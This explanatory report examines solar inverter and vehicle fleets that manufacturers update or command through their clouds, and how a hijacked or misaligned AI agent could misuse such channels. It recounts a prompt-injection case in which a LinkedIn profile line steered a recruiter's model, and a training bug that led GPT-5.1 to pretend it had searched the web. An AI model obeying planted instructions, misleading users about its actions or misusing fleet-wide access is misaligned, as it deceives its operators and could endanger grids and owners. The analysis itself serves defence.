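# Remotely updatable inverters and robots as targets for compromised AI agents

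## Remote updates, device fleets and compromised AI agents

Manufacturers can change the software in solar inverters, home batteries, cars and robots over the internet. An inverter converts the direct current of solar panels or batteries into the alternating current of the grid. Its firmware is the stored software that runs its hardware. The update channel is the whole path that new firmware and settings take from the manufacturer to the device, including the servers, cryptographic keys and checks along it. One company can reach hundreds of thousands of machines through its update channel, and so could anyone who took over that channel.

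Engineers have mostly pictured that intruder as a criminal group or a hostile state. A newer possibility is an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a command line or a device's controls. Companies give agents network access so they can do useful work, but an agent could use that access against its operator if an outsider took it over or if training gave it unintended aims. How much harm it could do depends largely on what the update channel accepts, from whom, and how many devices it reaches.

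### How an update reaches a device

Suppose an inverter manufacturer finds a flaw in its firmware and wants to fix it on every unit it has sold. *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) gives a reference design for doing this, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Products differ, but an ordinary update runs roughly as follows.

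A developer corrects the code and builds a firmware image, the file that will replace the old software. The image comes with a manifest, a short record of who made it, which device models it fits and its place in the version sequence. Every later stage relies on this one, because their checks can establish where the code came from but not whether it is any good.

The next step is code signing, which attaches a cryptographic signature to the software so that a device can check who approved it. The manufacturer signs with a secret private key, and each device holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one. *An Efficiency Firmware Verification Framework for Public Key Infrastructure with Smart Grid* (2025) describes a design for devices such as smart meters in which the developer uploads the file to a signing site and an administrator reviews it before signing.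 The security of this step depends on the administrator's judgement and the secrecy of the key. Anyone who stole the key could sign firmware that every device would accept, so some designs split it among several holders.

The signed file then goes to a server. For most home inverters, this server is part of the vendor cloud, the manufacturer's servers through which owners and the manufacturer monitor, command and update devices. Moran and colleagues write that the developer who wrote the firmware should not be able to upload it and start the update alone, and that whoever operates the devices decides when it goes out. Home solar manufacturers often both write the firmware and decide when to release it, so the separation between these jobs depends on the manufacturer's internal rules.

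*Firmware over-the-air programming techniques for IoT networks* (2020), a survey, describes a system named ASSURED in which devices check the manufacturer's signature themselves, so the firmware's distributor can be entirely untrusted. An intruder on the distributor's server could hold back an update but not alter it. Firmware signing does not by itself protect the everyday commands that such servers also send.

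The inverter downloads the file over the building's internet connection or a SIM card. Some devices check the server for updates at intervals, while others wait for a notice, which lets the manufacturer react faster. Before installing an update, the device compares the manifest with what it already holds. It checks that the signature matches a key it accepts, that the file has not changed since signing, that the update fits this model, and that it is newer than the firmware now running. The last check is needed because an attacker could replay a genuine old version with known flaws. *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices* (2021) includes this among the attacks an update system has to stop. All of these checks rely on the keys that the manufacturer loaded beforehand and on the checking code itself.

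In the last step, the device restarts, and the bootloader, a small program that runs before anything else, checks the new firmware again and starts it. If the firmware is invalid, according to Moran and colleagues, the bootloader can recover only by starting another valid copy, such as the previous version, or by obtaining a new one. Engineers generally don't update the bootloader itself, since a failed update could leave the device unable to start. Faulty firmware passes all these checks if it is correctly signed.

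Much solar equipment falls short of the design. The trade magazine pv Europe lists firmware updates sent without reliable verification among the sector's security gaps. *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), written by the consultancy DNV for the trade association SolarPower Europe, reports that some inverters in homes and small businesses exchange data with the cloud without any protection, and that default usernames and passwords are very common in plants of every size.

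### Why manufacturers and owners want remote updates

Moran and colleagues describe an update as "essentially authorized remote code execution", meaning permission to run new code on a distant machine. Manufacturers accept the danger because having no updates is usually worse. People keep finding flaws in software, and a device that nobody can update keeps its flaws for life. Many networked devices also work for years in places that are too expensive to visit, and have no screen to ask for consent, so Moran and colleagues expect these devices to update without a human involved.

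The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also recommends regular updates of inverter software in its guidelines for homeowners, *Home Solar Energy System Cybersecurity Guidelines* (2025). But DNV found that low-cost manufacturers seldom issue updates, and that outside the higher-value brands nobody presses installers to apply them. DNV assumed that 70% of residential and small commercial systems connect to the internet but thinks the true share is above 90%, partly because some manufacturers limit the warranty on units kept offline.

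Automatic updates carry risks for machines that move or power things. NIST warned in *Considerations for Managing IoT Cybersecurity and Privacy Risks* (2019) that automatic patching could make critical services unavailable and endanger people. Few homeowners can use the two alternatives that NIST thought might be reasonable for an organisation: scheduling a patch for when staff are on site and ready to react, or leaving certain devices unpatched and tightly restricting access to them.

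### Reading data, sending commands and replacing firmware

"Remote access" to a machine covers three kinds of power, and reports of security incidents do not always make clear which one they mean.

- Reading data lets someone see what a device measures: an inverter's output, say, or its fault messages. The direct risk is to privacy, though the data can also help an intruder plan.
- Sending commands lets someone start or stop the device, change its output or alter its settings, such as the range of grid voltage and frequency within which an inverter stays connected. The existing firmware still decides which commands it will carry out.
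- Replacing firmware removes that limit. New firmware can change what the device does, what it reports about itself and whether it accepts any later command or update.

In home and small commercial solar, according to SolarPower Europe, owners often need only to read data. Installers need to read data and change settings, generally on their own installations. The operator of a virtual power plant, a company that runs many small systems as if they were one power station, can send commands. Smart-home services often get full access. The manufacturer can typically read data, change settings and send commands. Because outside companies connect through its cloud, it also sets everyone else's level of access. At solar farms above about 1,000 kilowatts, the manufacturer usually has no direct access once the plant is running, though it still supplies the firmware.

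Some products barely limit what each party with remote access can do. DNV assumed in its risk assessment that any remote access includes control and software updates, because its site assessments often found a lack of access control. This is a deliberate worst case, and DNV acknowledges that many brands do limit what each party can do.

### Fleets and physical devices

A fleet is all the devices that one party can update or command through the same channel. In 2015 the inverter maker Enphase and the utility Hawaiian Electric changed the settings of some 800,000 microinverters, small inverters attached to individual solar panels, in a single day on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. IEEE Spectrum's *In One Day, 800,000 Microinverters Remotely Retrofitted on Oahu* put their combined output at up to 140 megawatts, nearly that of the state's largest conventional power plant, and their share of the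 island's distributed solar capacity at roughly 60%. Standards had required solar systems to switch off at the first sign of abnormal voltage or frequency, a problem on a small island grid that falling trees and lightning easily disturb. The new settings kept the inverters running through brief disturbances.

Enphase sent new parameters but no new firmware, so the operation required only the ability to send commands. The microinverters were already in contact with its cloud every five minutes. Enphase estimated that it had saved tens of millions of dollars by not sending people to the sites.

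The features that made that saving possible also make a fleet dangerous if a malicious party controls it. One authority made the decision for about 800,000 devices. Their software was similar enough for one change to suit them all, so a flaw in it would have been just as widespread. The change also took effect everywhere within a day, whereas a technician who enters a wrong setting on a roof affects only one house. Manufacturers can limit a mistake by releasing updates in stages, starting with a few devices.

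Laptops also come in fleets, and companies update thousands of them overnight, but inverters and robots can change something physical. NIST calls this ability actuating, and its examples include heating coils, door locks and robotic arms. NIST argues that for many of these machines, it is more important to keep them working and free from tampering than to prevent data theft, the usual worry with ordinary computers.

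Repair is also harder. Someone with a broken laptop can reinstall the software or take it to a shop, but an inverter that no longer starts may need a technician on site, so repairing a hundred thousand of them could take a hundred thousand visits. Owners may also be slow to notice trouble because many networked devices are what NIST calls black boxes, which reveal little about their software or the outside services they contact.

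### Hijacked and misaligned agents

In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus software that gives the model tools. CAISI adds that companies can deploy such systems with little or no human oversight. A compromised agent is one that works against its operator's interests, whether through hijacking or misalignment.

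An agent is hijacked when an outsider steers it. Agents built on language models generally receive their operator's instructions and the material they are working on as one combined input, so they may treat a sentence hidden in an email or a web page as an instruction. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* treats this as the latest form of an old computer security problem, the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. In a harmless case, Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, added a line to his LinkedIn profile asking any language model that read it to include a recipe for flan. NDTV reported that he then received a recruiter's message containing a job opportunity and a full flan recipe. Prompt injection experiments have confirmed that harmful instructions can work in the same way.

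A misaligned agent acts against its operator's wishes because of aims it learned in training, without any outsider's involvement. Developers train models by rewarding certain behaviour, and they sometimes reward the wrong behaviour by mistake. OpenAI found a mild case in its model GPT-5.1. A training bug had rewarded superficial use of web tools, and the model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This habit is barely an aim, but it misled users and came from training rather than from an attacker.

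The term "compromised" has no settled meaning. CAISI's request classes misaligned models as "uncompromised" because nobody has tampered with them. In what follows, "compromised" covers both misaligned agents and those that have been tampered with. The distinction matters mainly for defence, because filtering what an agent reads may prevent a hijacking but does nothing about misalignment. Restricting what the agent can reach helps in both cases.

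An agent's access depends on its job. A coding agent at a manufacturer might help write the firmware, another agent might manage updates in the vendor cloud, and a homeowner's assistant might control a single inverter. Code signing offers little protection against a compromised coding agent, because the manufacturer would sign its work as usual unless a reviewer spotted the problem. The homeowner's assistant could do no more than its owner's account allows, which should limit it to one house. In its January 2026 request, CAISI asked companies how they manage the risks of agents that interact with machinery and networked devices, so the US government did not regard good practice as established.

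### Four questions for each case

Most public incidents involving update channels had nothing to do with AI. They can still indicate what a compromised agent with the same access could bring about, provided that each one answers the same questions:

1. Who had access, and to which of the three powers?
2. How many devices did it reach?
3. What physically happened?
4. How did recovery go?

In October 2025, the manufacturer FCA US used its legitimate access to replace firmware in the network connection unit of its Jeep Wrangler 4xe hybrids, and accidentally introduced a fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, lists 24,238 vehicles. The new firmware could make the processor that controls the hybrid drive reset itself, and a reset on the road could cut the engine's power to the wheels without warning. The regulator had received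 over 200 complaints by October 14. FCA US knew of no accidents or injuries.

Recovery was quick for a recall. FCA US stopped the power losses with a change on its own servers while it worked on a permanent remedy. Hurd (2025) reported in *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes* that rolling back the update solved the problem, but by then numerous owners had left their cars at dealers, many by tow truck. The remote repair presumably worked because the cars could still reach the manufacturer. If the faulty firmware had also broken that connection, all 24,238 cars might have needed a workshop.

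## The 2025 reports of undocumented communication devices in inverters

On May 14, 2025, Reuters reported that some Chinese-made solar inverters contained communication devices that their buyers did not know about. US transport agencies and members of Congress have since repeated the report in official warnings. Inspectors do sometimes find undocumented parts in energy equipment, but nobody has published evidence that a manufacturer hid a radio in an inverter to control it.

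### What Reuters reported

The story, which TechCentral republished, relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that US experts who take grid equipment apart to look for security problems had found communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters, and that the product documents did not list these devices. Only one of the two said that undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, had also turned up in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. The story mentioned cellular radios only in connection with batteries.

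Both people said the devices could let someone bypass firewalls remotely, with potentially catastrophic consequences. One called this "a built-in way to physically destroy the grid". Other experts told Reuters that an intruder who switched off inverters or changed their settings could cause widespread blackouts, and that in Europe control over just 3 to 4 gigawatts might be enough.

The two sources would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. Reuters could not determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had opened, so readers could not tell whether such devices were common or rare. No one has published the affected models, a technical report, or evidence that anyone used one of the devices.

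The biggest gap in the evidence is probably the lack of a technical report. A radio chip on a circuit board may have no antenna, no mobile subscription and no software to run it. Even a working radio might connect only to a temperature sensor. A technical report would trace the radio's connections to show whether it allowed someone to read data, send commands or replace firmware. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether it allowed any of these.

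None of the people the story quoted by name claimed to have seen a device. Mike Rogers, a former director of the US National Security Agency, said China sees value in being able to disrupt other countries' core infrastructure. Uri Sadot of SolarEdge, an Israeli inverter manufacturer that competes with the Chinese ones, discussed what could happen if someone took control of enough home inverters.

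The US Department of Energy neither confirmed nor denied the discovery. A spokesman told Reuters that manufacturers often fail to disclose and document what their products can do. He said the functionality might not be malicious, but buyers needed to fully understand what they were getting. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "distorting and smearing" China's infrastructure achievements.

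The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more detail and credible named sources. The solar trade publication pv magazine said it could not verify the information. Garikoitz Sarriegi, a project manager at the solar consultancy Kiwa PI Berlin, told pv magazine that cybersecurity was a real problem but that people should take this report "with a grain of salt".

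Some of the alarm came from groups with a commercial interest. In PV Tech's *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* (2025), the head of the main US solar trade body called the issue serious and said it was another reason to keep tax credits for American manufacturing. Earlier the same month, the European Solar Manufacturing Council, which represents European producers, had called for limits on remote access by "high risk" Chinese manufacturers. Neither group offered new evidence for the story, though their commercial interest doesn't make it false.

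### Why a hidden radio matters to a defender

According to Reuters, utilities know that inverters allow remote access and typically install firewalls to stop the inverters from communicating directly with China. A firewall sits between a site's network and the internet. It allows or blocks each attempted connection according to a set of rules, and can record each attempt. For example, an operator might let an inverter contact only one approved server.

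A firewall can block or record only the traffic that passes through it. An inverter with its own cellular radio could bypass the firewall by contacting a phone mast directly, and it would still appear to the operator to be following every rule. If the radio also connected to the part of the inverter that accepts new software, it would be a second update channel, which the operator could not close without first discovering it.

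A hidden radio works only with a signal and a mobile subscription, and the phone company can see that a device has connected. The US Federal Highway Administration advised road authorities in August 2025 to scan their equipment for unexpected radio signals and to disable or remove any undocumented radios, according to TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025). But a scan detects only radios that are transmitting at the time. Finding a silent one requires opening the device and comparing its parts with its documentation, which takes far longer and works only if the documentation is accurate.

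### Undocumented parts, remote functions and backdoors

Press reports and official warnings have used words like "rogue" loosely. Three different things need separating, because each takes different evidence to establish:

- An undocumented part is a component that the product's documents leave out. An inspector can establish this by comparing the circuit board with the parts list. The part may do nothing at all.
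- A documented remote function is access that the manufacturer declares, such as monitoring or firmware updates. It can be very powerful: Enphase used one for its mass change of settings in Hawaii.
- A deliberate backdoor is access that somebody concealed in order to get around the owner's controls. Investigators would have to show that it works and that somebody meant to hide it.

Undocumented parts can have ordinary causes. Idaho National Laboratory (2024), a US government research centre, described several in a study of the supply chain for large grid batteries. Battery manufacturers commonly collect performance data from their whole fleet to catch early signs of failure. To send this data, a battery system has to communicate outside the firewall of the utility or of the integrator, the company that assembles the complete system. According to the laboratory, large American vendors such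 as Tesla and Fluence also do this, but reduce the risk by keeping the link separate from the controls. The laboratory found that most installations document such links poorly, so an inspector who opened one of these batteries could well find an undocumented modem used only for monitoring.

The company that sells the finished battery may not know what is inside it either. According to the laboratory, supply contracts often forbid integrators, even American ones, from inspecting or reverse-engineering the components they buy. Manufacturers also use much the same hardware in different products and enable different functions in each, which could leave unused parts on a board.

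None of this rules out a backdoor. A manufacturer could disguise one as a monitoring link, and a link installed in good faith could become dangerous if it reached the controls. The laboratory listed this weakness among the technical problems with Chinese power equipment, describing quality monitoring through a direct connection to an offshore site without the separation from control that standards call for. It also listed direct offshore connections for managing firmware, which would give a hostile manufacturer a way in without any secret hardware.

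### What the Energy Department found

The Energy Department had inverters examined in response to the press reports. It shared its analysis, dated January 20, 2026, with some companies in the energy industry but did not release it publicly. WKZO, a Michigan radio station, reported the main conclusion, that there was "no definitive evidence of intentionally introduced malicious wireless functionality" in the inverters examined. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) reported that national laboratories had inspected about 30 inverters. Two did not match their documentation, and the laboratories judged the differences unintentional and non-malicious.

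This is the most important follow-up to the Reuters story. It weakens the more alarming part of the story but gives some support to the milder part, since two mismatches in about 30 inverters suggest that buyers can't fully rely on the documents.

Thirty is a small sample, though. Suppose one inverter in ten had a backdoor and inspectors always recognised one when they saw it. The chance of picking 30 inverters at random and finding no backdoors would be 0.9^30, or about 4%, so a clean result would be good evidence against backdoors that common. If only one in a hundred had a backdoor, the chance would be about 74%, and a clean result would be weak evidence. A manufacturer would also probably put a backdoor in particular models, and there are many to check. Idaho National Laboratory counted 96 manufacturers and more than 1,500 eligible models on California's approved list alone, and thought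 it would be nearly impossible to analyse them all thoroughly.

The published conclusion also concerns inverters, whereas the specific claim about cellular radios concerned batteries. The department did not release the analysis, so outsiders can't check whether the laboratories examined any of the products Reuters's sources were referring to.

The department still advised the industry to take precautions against undocumented wireless links. According to pv magazine, it recommended grading the risk by whether the companies that make and install an inverter are under foreign ownership, control or influence. It also suggested analyzing firmware in detail and hiring US-based companies for operation and maintenance. Buyers would have reason to do these things even if every undocumented part turned out to be harmless.

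Other officials continued to treat the original story as established. A group of US lawmakers cited it in a letter to the Commerce Department, warning that "rogue" components could bypass firewalls (Rep. Fulcher's office, 2025). On January 29, 2026, nine days after the date on the Energy Department's analysis, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) warned railways that their inverters and batteries could contain unexplained communication devices. Railways use this equipment to power signals, level crossings and hazard detectors, often in places without a grid supply.

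FRA's *Railroad Operating Technology Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01* (2026) cites the Reuters story and calls it "corroborated" by an Energy Department report from 2024. That report appears to be the Idaho National Laboratory study, which came out months before the Reuters story. Its chapters on vulnerabilities and communications cover poor documentation and remote access by manufacturers but do not report a hidden radio in any product. The study supports FRA's general concern and its advice to treat inverters as networked equipment, but it does not corroborate what the two unnamed sources said. FRA did not mention the January analysis.

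These warnings therefore add little to the evidence, because they trace back to the same two people. The US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), barred new foreign-made inverters in July 2026, but the reasons it quoted concerned remote connectivity in general. It narrowed the ban within a month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (2026). DW, the German broadcaster, reported no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

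### Comparable cases, from weakest to strongest evidence

The Federal Highway Administration's advisory of August 20, 2025 sounds the most definite of the reports but has the weakest public evidence. The agency wrote that undocumented cellular radios had turned up "in certain foreign-manufactured power inverters and BMS", meaning battery management systems, which monitor and protect batteries. It listed road signs, traffic cameras, weather stations and car chargers among the equipment that such inverters and battery systems power, and warned of simultaneous outages and data theft. This went further than Reuters, which had not specified cellular radios in inverters, but the agency did not say which country the products came from. The Department of Transportation told Reuters that the advisory "summarises public and unclassified reporting", according to TimesLIVE. The agency also referred to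 federal and state-level reporting and to national assessments, so it may have had information beyond the Reuters story, but the advisory can't count as separate confirmation until someone publishes that information.

The Reuters story had two sources who described the finding directly, and the later inspections lend some support to the claim that documents and devices do not always match. No named person has confirmed that the devices exist.

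A week after the earlier Reuters story, Jacobsen and McFarlane of Reuters reported that a routine examination in Denmark had found unexplained components on circuit boards meant for the country's energy supply equipment. Their source, Jørgen Christensen, technical director of the industry group Green Power Denmark, said the boards might have been designed for several purposes, which would explain the extra components, and that the supplier possibly had no malicious intent. He thought the components should not have been there either way. He would not say which country the equipment came from, who was investigating or what the components could do.

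Christensen later told pv magazine that the components had nothing to do with solar inverters, and he never described them as radios. The Danish case therefore does not confirm the American story. It is decent evidence of an undocumented part, found before anyone installed it, but not of remote access. The investigation was still open when pv magazine reported on it.

The public evidence about port cranes is more specific about who made the equipment, what kind of part was found and roughly where. In 2024, US congressional committees reported that investigators had found cellular modems on some cranes at American ports, and that the modems were not covered by the ports' contracts with the manufacturer, ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned company that built most of the large cranes at US ports. The committees warned that the modems could bypass port firewalls, but did not show that anyone had used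 one to disrupt a port. Modems of this kind also have a plausible use in monitoring and maintenance, and ZPMC denied that its cranes were a security risk. Unlike the Danish case, this one establishes that undocumented communication equipment was present, but its purpose remains in dispute.

The best evidence comes from Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo region, which tested its own electric buses in 2025 and published the results under its own name. Ruter took a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL into an underground mine to cut them off from outside signals. It found that Yutong had remote access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics, including access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not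 receive software updates over the air. Ruter did not accuse Yutong of misusing its access.

Ruter's finding concerned an ordinary remote function that manufacturers offer as a convenience and that requires no hidden component. An operator could remove every undocumented radio from its equipment and still depend on whoever controls the manufacturer's update channel, including a compromised AI agent. An agent that managed updates in the vendor's cloud would already have access to the equipment, whereas to exploit a secret radio it would first have to know that the radio existed and how to reach it.

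## Inverter fleets controlled through the manufacturer's cloud

In November 2024, some solar inverters in the Americas stopped working and displayed a message about where their owners were allowed to use them. Deye, the Chinese company that made them, had built the check responsible into its ordinary firmware rather than relying on a hidden radio. In 2026, a German security researcher gained access to administrator accounts that could control about 470,000 solar systems in Europe, also through a channel that every owner knew about. The public evidence on these documented channels is much better than the evidence on hidden radios because it includes named companies, named researchers and, in most cases, a count of devices.

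### The Deye shutdown of November 2024

Deye sells inverters under its own name and makes them for Sol-Ark, an American brand. *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, an article on the German IT blog Borncity, reports that Sol-Ark had held the exclusive right to sell Deye's inverters in the US since 2018. Several other companies sold Deye-branded units there anyway, and Sol-Ark went to court over it. From about November 15, 2024, some of those units stopped working. A photographed screen listed the US, the UK and Pakistan as places where the inverter was not permitted, with a company to contact in each.

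Early accounts blamed the wrong company or the wrong product. According to one headline, Sol-Ark had disabled the inverters. In the forum thread *Sol-ark counterfeit inverters bricking*, an Ohio installer, solarken, told other electricians that the units were counterfeits and that some kind of firmware update had disabled them. Another member replied that they were grey-market imports, genuine products sold outside the official channel. Many owners apparently did not know this. Borncity later added a correction that the shutdown had not affected any Sol-Ark-branded inverters.

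In a reply that the German technology site heise online published in *Photovoltaics*, Deye said that "a few inverters", all in the US, had shown a pop-up message, and that it had not "remotely controlled or affected the devices in any way". It said its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised and automatically display the message if the check fails. Deye presented this as a safety measure against inverters that lacked UL certification, a US safety standard. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions.

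Deye did not explain how an inverter checks whether it is authorised. If the inverter queries one of Deye's servers, Deye can disable a unit by changing a database entry, without sending the unit a command. If the rule is in the firmware, Deye has been able to disable the unit since it installed that firmware. The reports all came within days of one another, which suggests a change on a server, a new firmware version or a date written into the old one. In each case, Deye's software stopped the inverters under a rule that Deye had set. It remains unproven whether somebody at Deye triggered the shutdown that week.

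The sales dispute was probably the reason for the rule. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor of Sol-Ark, wrote on November 19 that the on-screen messages mentioned exclusivity agreements, which have nothing to do with electrical safety. Sol-Ark complained that the message made it look responsible for servicing units it had never sold. Deye may also have cared about certification, since an uncertified import breaks both the safety rules and the sales contract.

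Nobody has published a count of the inverters that stopped. Deye's "a few" is the only figure from a company involved, and its claim that they were all in the US conflicts with reports that Borncity collected from Canada and Panama. Recovery is just as poorly documented. Deye advised owners to contact their seller or Deye itself to obtain approval, while Sol-Ark offered them replacement inverters at a reduced price until the end of the year. One commenter on the Borncity article, who has a house in Costa Rica, wrote that he had no electricity or running water for 16 days until Deye sent him an unlock code. If his account is accurate, the shutdown left the hardware intact, but only Deye could reverse it. He also found different firmware on the inverter afterwards and needed Deye's help again to update it.

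If Deye's check does consult a server, an AI agent with permission to edit the list of authorised units could cause the same kind of shutdown. Code signing would not prevent this, because the inverters would be running unmodified firmware as designed.

### Forescout's study of six manufacturers

Deye was using its own system, but outsiders might have been able to use it too. *60 Hurts per Second*, a report by the security company Bitdefender, described flaws in the management platforms of Deye and Solarman, another Chinese company. It estimated that 195 gigawatts of solar capacity were at risk, about 20% of the world's total.

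*SUN:DOWN* (2025), by the American security company Forescout, is the broadest public examination of such platforms. It covers the six largest inverter manufacturers by 2022 shipments: Huawei, Sungrow, Ginlong Solis, Growatt, GoodWe and SMA. All are Chinese except SMA, which is German. The research examined the inverters and the mobile apps, cloud services and communication hardware around them.

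It found 46 new vulnerabilities, all in products of Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. Some cloud services failed to check whether a user had permission to see or control a particular device. Others accepted uploaded files that could run as programs on the manufacturer's server. It also found passwords built into an app, memory errors in a communication dongle (the plug-in part that connects an inverter to the internet) and a firmware update process that did not check who sent the update. The possible results ranged from leaks of personal data to control of other people's inverters.

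The researchers found nothing significant at Huawei, Solis or GoodWe, but they warned that this does not mean those companies' systems are secure, because they had limited time for each manufacturer and no test accounts for some. The total of 46 flaws is also a poor measure of the danger, since the only flaw the study describes at SMA could have let an attacker run code on the company's cloud platform.

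Forescout also catalogued 93 earlier vulnerabilities in the products of 34 solar companies. It rated 80% of the vulnerabilities high or critical, and 30 of them scored 9.8 or 10 out of 10, which usually means that an attacker can take full control of the affected system. The scores don't reflect how much solar capacity each flaw affects. The totals also depend on which products researchers examined. For example, disclosures peaked in 2017 because of large batches concerning SMA and one other company.

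Forescout found that 38% of the known flaws affected monitoring products and 25% affected cloud services, while only 15% affected the inverters themselves, so testing the inverter alone would miss most of them. A flaw in a cloud service can also expose every device connected to it, whereas breaking into one monitoring unit normally gives an intruder access to one site.

Forescout sells products that detect and isolate vulnerable devices, and it described them at the end of its announcement of the study. That is a reason for caution about its blackout scenarios. It is a weaker reason to doubt the flaws themselves, because all three manufacturers had patched the reported issues by the time the study came out in March 2025, according to Forescout (2025).

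Intruders can use stolen customer logins to get into a manufacturer's cloud without exploiting a flaw in it. In September 2024 a group called Just Evil claimed access to the iSolarCloud accounts, on Sungrow's solar monitoring platform, of 22 customers of the Lithuanian energy company Ignitis, including two hospitals. According to a report that Forescout quotes, the group had stolen the logins with malware on customers' computers or phones. This gave it the same access as those customers, and nobody has reported that it gained any more.

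### The Sungrow cloud flaw of 2026

A much larger finding on the same platform became public in October 2026. Marlon Starkloff of the German security firm Jakkaru found a login fault that let him into accounts without a password. *Sungrow-Cloud* (Jendrischik, 2026) reports that he eventually reached the accounts of Sungrow's own administrators. Those accounts could list, change, start and stop every system in a region, including batteries, and install new firmware on any device connected to the cloud, which would have given an intruder all three kinds of remote access.

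The German newspaper Die Zeit worked out that about 470,000 Sungrow systems in Europe are connected to the cloud. Nearly 250,000 of those are in Germany, with a combined peak output of 7.8 gigawatts. That averages about 31 kilowatts per system. Forescout puts a typical home system at 5 to 15 kilowatts, so businesses presumably account for much of the German total. A screenshot from late August showed the European systems producing 17.59 gigawatts.

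Sungrow runs separate servers for Europe, China, Australia and the rest of the world, but all four used the same login software and so had the same fault. Regional servers can keep data in one jurisdiction or limit the damage from a stolen regional password, but they don't protect against a flaw in code they share.

Sungrow installed an emergency fix within a day of Jakkaru's report, and Starkloff called its security team's communication excellent. The company told Die Zeit that, according to its internal findings, nobody else had exploited the flaw. It did not answer when asked whether it had informed customers and authorities. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security rated the incident critical. Nobody carried out the mass shutdown described in the headlines, which was inferred from what administrator accounts can do.

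Jakkaru recommended that manufacturers separate the customer platform from the administrators' platform, so that a break-in at one customer's account could not give access to the whole fleet. It also advised owners to connect their systems only for firmware updates where possible. That would block everyday remote commands most of the time but leave open firmware updates, the most powerful kind of access. Its value therefore depends on whether the inverter properly checks the updates it receives.

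An AI agent could have the same access without exploiting any flaw if the manufacturer granted it. An agent that handled support requests might need to restart customers' inverters, and the simplest way to allow this would be to give it an account that can restart all of them. If an outsider then hijacked the agent, the login system would still accept it because its account is authorised.

AI also makes flaws in these platforms quicker to find. Jakkaru had earlier examined an APsystems microinverter, and heise online's *APsystems* reported that the device's weaknesses let an attacker install manipulated firmware. The researchers used AI models, including Google's Gemini Pro, to analyse its existing firmware. Starkloff said in pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026) that such work now takes a few hours instead of several days. Manufacturers can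 use the same tools to find their own mistakes before attackers do.

### The hijacked monitoring devices in Japan

Criminals who have broken into solar equipment so far have mostly had aims other than controlling the electricity. On May 1, 2024, attackers used about 800 monitoring devices at Japanese solar plants to steal money through online banking. They used the devices, a model called SolarView Compact from the Japanese manufacturer Contec, as ordinary internet-connected computers.

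In pv magazine's *What happens when malware hits PV systems* (2024), Hiroyuki Ikegami, chief technology officer of the Japanese solar security firm Girasol Energy, said the attack did no technical or financial damage to the plants. He compared it to "using an empty house for illegal activities". Thieves who use a device this way benefit from keeping the plant running, because an owner who notices nothing will not remove them. Ikegami believed nobody discovered the break-in until police investigated the bank fraud.

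It is less clear who the attackers were. Nadeau (2024) reported in *Attackers hijack solar panel monitoring devices in Japan* that the South Korean security firm S2W blamed a group known as Hacker CN. Girasol described the malware as random, the kind that automated programs spread to any vulnerable computer they find. Forescout noted the disagreement but did not settle it.

Contec found 19 vulnerabilities in the product between 2021 and 2023 and had issued patches since 2021, but the owners of the hijacked devices had not installed them. JVN (2022), a Japanese public database of software flaws, had also advised owners to put the devices behind a firewall and change the default passwords, but some owners left them directly reachable from the internet. According to TechRadar's *35,000 solar PV devices hit by dozens of vulnerabilities and weaknesses*, the number of SolarView devices exposed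 this way rose by 350% over two years.

Unlike the Sungrow flaw, this weakness had to be exploited, and repaired by owners, one device at a time. The same article put the number of solar devices exposed to the internet at about 35,000, 76% of them in Europe. In October 2026, Casey (2026) reported a Dutch team's lower count for Europe in *Researchers find almost 8,000 European solar energy systems exposed to internet cyberattacks*. The two counts probably covered different equipment, and an exposed device is not necessarily vulnerable. But even the higher count is far below the 470,000 systems that a single Sungrow administrator could reach, most of which would never appear in a search for exposed devices.

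### Market concentration

Two companies dominate the market for new inverters. Huawei shipped 176 gigawatts in 2024 and Sungrow 148, together 55% of the world total, according to the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie's announcement *Global PV inverter shipments grew by 10% in 2024 to 589 GWac*. Both companies had their highest shares ever, and no other manufacturer had more than 5%. Nine of the ten largest manufacturers had their headquarters in China.

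The top ten solar inverter manufacturers accounted for 71% of the world market in the first half of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Huawei and Sungrow lead global solar inverter market share*. For 2026 the consultancy assessed 23 manufacturers that together had made about 90% of the previous year's shipments. Sixteen of them were Chinese, according to its *Sungrow and Huawei retain top positions*.

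Suppose a country has 20 gigawatts of solar capacity connected to manufacturers' clouds. If 20 companies each controlled an equal share, an intruder in one cloud could reach 1 gigawatt. If Huawei's share of the fleet matched its 30% share of world shipments in 2024, an intruder in its cloud could reach 6 gigawatts. Concentration might not raise the average amount at risk, since 20 companies offer 20 places to break in, but it would make the largest possible single loss six times as big. A grid can withstand several small losses on different days much more easily than one large loss.

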